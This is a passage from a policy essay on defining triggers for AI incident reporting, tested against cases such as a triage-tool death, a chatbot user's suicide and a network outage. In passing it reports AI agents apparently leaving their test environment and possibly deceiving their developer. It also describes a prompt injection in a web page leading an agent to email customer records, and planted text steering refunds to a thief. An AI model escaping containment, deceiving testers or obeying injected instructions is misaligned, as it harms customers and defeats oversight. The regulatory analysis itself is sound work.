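In the triage death, the hospital knows on day 1 that the patient died within 24 hours of a low rating, so it owes a notice by day 4. By day 15 the post-mortem and the blank oxygen field make it reasonable to suspect the tool, and the fuller report is due by day 30. The engineers report their finding around day 200. They may explain how the tool handles blank fields and still conclude that nobody knows what the nurse would have done without it.

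Using the invented figures from earlier, a hospital would send about six notices a year about critically ill patients whom the tool missed. A thousand such hospitals would send about 6,000, some of them about patients whom nobody could have saved. The rule would miss a patient who died on the third day. To detect a tool that rates people over 80 slightly too low, officials would have to pool the notices. They would also have to estimate use separately from harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends for AI incidents in general.

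OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach within three days of learning that its agents had left their test environment. Arnold and Llerena explain that, under the deception provision of the state laws, someone would first have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve their task.

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause for months. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent testing failures on faulty test environments rather than on models outsmarting their testers. A definition that doesn't depend on cause would require a notice under either explanation.

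Under this trigger, companies would report too many incidents if they treated every minor breach of a rule as "significant", and too few if they treated almost none as significant, so regulators would have to publish examples. The trigger would also miss actions that nobody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

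Suppose a prompt injection hidden in a web page leads a company's agent to email customer records to a stranger, which its operator has forbidden. The company must report this on the same terms as if the agent had done it on its own. On the form, the company must say whether an outsider directed the action, but it can answer "unknown" until it has rerun the task without the hidden text.

A company would not need to report each attempt its filters block, since a busy company might block thousands a day. A monthly total would give officials most of what they need. The trigger would miss attacks that misuse something the agent is allowed to do. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $50, and planted text persuades it to send 10,000 of them to a thief, every refund is within its limits. The regulator could catch this by listing large financial losses among the outcomes.

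**A chatbot user's suicide.** A time window alone would produce an unmanageable number of coincidental reports, as the earlier calculation showed, so the rule has to require a closer connection. The company could be required to file a notice when it learns that a user has died by suicide and that either a relative blames the chatbot or the user had discussed suicide with it in the previous 30 days. If the conversations show that the chatbot encouraged the user or ignored clear warnings, the company would have to file a fuller report. The cause may never be established, for the reason Gomez and colleagues gave.

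Many notices would concern conversations in which the chatbot responded well, because people in distress talk to chatbots about it. The rule would miss cases where the family never looked at the person's phone, and harm that builds up without any mention of suicide. Only a separate trigger based on the rate of harm among all users could detect that second kind of case.

This kind of connection would also have covered the school shooting that Gomez and colleagues' framework excluded, if the regulator had listed killings by users who had discussed violence with a chatbot. Whether or not the chatbot had caused the attack, officials could have asked whether anyone at the company had seen the conversations and why nobody had warned the police.

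In another invented case, a payment network fails for six hours for unknown reasons, and an AI agent had changed settings on some of its servers that morning. The timing is weak evidence that the agent caused the failure if it changes settings often. If it does so on 300 days a year, about 82% of outages (300 / 365) will happen on such a day even if the agent never causes one. A rule that required a report whenever AI was in use would soon cover nearly every outage.

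Operators of essential services in the EU already have to report major disruptions whatever the cause. A regulator could add one question to that form, asking whether an AI system had changed or controlled the failed equipment in the previous 24 hours. A "yes" would start the duty to preserve logs and could lead to a fuller report if suspicion grew. This would avoid adding another form, which matters in the United States, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, according to Wei and Heim. The question would miss an outage caused by code that an AI model wrote two years earlier, and it wouldn't reach industries that don't have to report outages.

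### Events with nobody to report them

All five cases involve a company or operator that can send the notice. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting of incidents involving open models and agents, which people can download and run themselves. It describes University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Whoever released such a worm would not file a report. In the case of the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer, nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model.

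Victims and bystanders therefore need to be able to send notices too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let agents collect information and file reports, along with filters to prevent floods of spurious ones. Without such filters, a few badly configured agents could send more notices than officials could read.

### Checking what the definition misses

Regulators will notice a definition that is too wide more easily than one that is too narrow, because they receive the needless reports and hear companies complain about them, while events that go unreported draw no complaints. Over time this will push regulators towards narrower definitions, even if missing reports do more damage than needless ones.

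They can correct for this by examining a random sample of unreported events, if records of them exist. In the invented example with 10,000 events, the narrow definition leaves 9,900 unreported, of which 50 matter, so a sample of 1,000 would include about five that matter. The wide definition leaves 8,915 unreported, of which only 5 matter, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely include one or none. For the triage tool, a regulator could sample the records of patients who died more than 24 hours after a low rating. If several of those deaths mattered, the regulator should lengthen the window.
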